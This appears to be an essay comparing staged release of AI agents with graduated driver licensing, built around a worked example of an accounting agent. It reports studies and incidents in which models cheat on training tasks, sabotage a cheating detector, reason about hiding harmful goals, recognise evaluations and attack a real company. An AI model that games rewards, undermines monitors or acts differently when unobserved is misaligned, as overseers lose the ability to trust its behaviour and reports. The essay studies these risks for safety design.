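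The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in quite different tests, in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about hiding harmful goals. In a test where it worked as a coding assistant on safety research, it tried 12 per cent of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

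The researchers then tried to undo the damage with ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer. When the training used chat-like questions, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks. Its improvement depended on the setting in which it was corrected, much as a teenager may drive carefully only with a parent in the car.

Three changes did help. The first was to prevent the cheating, which also prevented the misbehaviour that followed from it. The second was to use a wider variety of situations in safety training. The third was to tell the model, during training, that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

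A likely reason is that the instruction changed what the act meant. A boy who tackles his brother in a rugby match isn't learning to attack people, but he might be if he tackled him in the kitchen after being told not to. However, the remedy doesn't stop the cheating itself, and designers can only permit tricks they have anticipated.

The study made cheating easy by supplying the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks, so its percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. But it shows that the spread can happen on real training tasks, which matters more for the proposal than the percentages. A program that quits early harms nobody, and the operators can easily delete it, but the reset leaves the learner with any habit it has formed. One of OpenAI's agents had a similar experience before the 2026 break-ins, when it earned a reward for copying a hidden library.

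High curiosity could make this worse. A system that tries many odd actions will find more flaws in its grader, and the task reward will then reinforce the actions that exploit those flaws for a higher score. Setting β to zero at deployment removes the curiosity that led the system to the flaws, but not the habit of exploiting them, which the task reward taught.

### Knowing when it is a test

Testing before release may miss such habits, because models can often recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. In Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, the model remarked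 on being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations, and it may have noticed more often without saying so.

A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently because of it. But its designers are then in the same position as Tom's father, whose long record of supervised drives could have come from either of two very different drivers. Models also don't always hold back when they know a situation is real. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company that it knew was real.

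### Widening a machine's permissions

The counterpart of graduated licensing is to release a system in stages, giving it more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. Take an agent that keeps a small company's accounts. Its stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Work on a copy of the accounts | Good results on hazards absent from its training, and a search of its runs for rewarded cheating |
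| Learner | Propose changes to the real accounts, which a bookkeeper approves one by one | The bookkeeper's record of refusals, kept separately for each kind of job |
| Restricted | Make reversible changes alone, up to £100 each | Checks on a random sample that the agent cannot predict, with near misses counted |
| Full | Send payments and tax returns | Continued checks, and a return to an earlier stage after a serious error |

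Evidence from the learner stage has the same weakness as evidence from driving with a parent. An agent that knows a bookkeeper will read every proposal may behave differently when she stops. The restricted stage matters most because the agent acts alone there, and the £100 limit keeps losses small if, like Tom, it behaves worse unsupervised.

Counting near misses provides evidence sooner. Gershon and colleagues would have learned little from crashes alone, because 90 teenagers don't have many. An agent's near misses would include refused proposals, attempts to open forbidden files, and payments that a limit blocked. But someone has to act on them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert had shown them what it was doing.

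The company should require more evidence before it gives the agent broader permissions. If the agent makes 3,000 changes at the restricted stage without a serious error, then by the rule of three its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it makes another 10,000 changes and each error loses at most £100, the company should expect to lose no more than about £1,000. If the limit rises to £100,000 per error, the expected loss at the same error rate could reach £1 million. To keep the expected loss at £1,000, the company would need an error rate below one in a million, and showing that would take about three million changes without a serious error.

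No small company will collect three million. It would have to justify the last stage partly by other means, such as a bank that holds large payments for a day, or else permanently require a person's approval for those payments. Waiting a fixed number of weeks would not be enough, because an agent that did nothing in that time would pass, and the driving studies give little support to relying on time alone.

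### Where the comparison with drivers fails

New drivers differ from one another. If one in a hundred has a dangerous habit, about one car in a hundred is dangerous. Copies of an agent share their bad habits, so running a thousand of them for a day is more like watching one teenager drive a thousand routes in a single day's weather than watching a thousand teenagers. Developers can take advantage of this by releasing a few copies first and holding back the rest if those go wrong.

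A driver also remains the same person after the test, but an AI company may replace the model behind an agent within months, and much of the evidence then describes a system that no longer exists. Even without a new model, an agent that keeps notes can change if it writes down a false belief, as some agents did on Cloos and colleagues' island. After each important change, the agent should go back at least one stage, though companies will find this tedious.

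Licensing authorities restrict teenagers from driving at night or with young passengers because many thousands of earlier teenagers crashed in those conditions, and a police officer can easily see whether a driver is breaking either rule. Nobody has comparable records for a new kind of agent. The conditions in which it is dangerous may be hard to identify beforehand, and an agent good at finding software flaws may be able to use that skill to lift its own restrictions, which a teenager cannot do by driving well.

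Staged release also protects people only from systems that go through the stages. A customer can connect a capable model to her own software and give it her company's bank password on the first day. She has then skipped the stages, as Ohio allows new drivers to do at eighteen, and she can predict little about what will happen from the developer's careful record of the restricted stage.

AI agents are easier than children in one respect, because their protection never has to end. A teenager has to drive alone eventually, since her parents have other things to do and she has her own life to lead. But if the evidence never becomes good enough for an accounting agent to send payments by itself, the company can keep the agent at the restricted stage for as long as it uses it.
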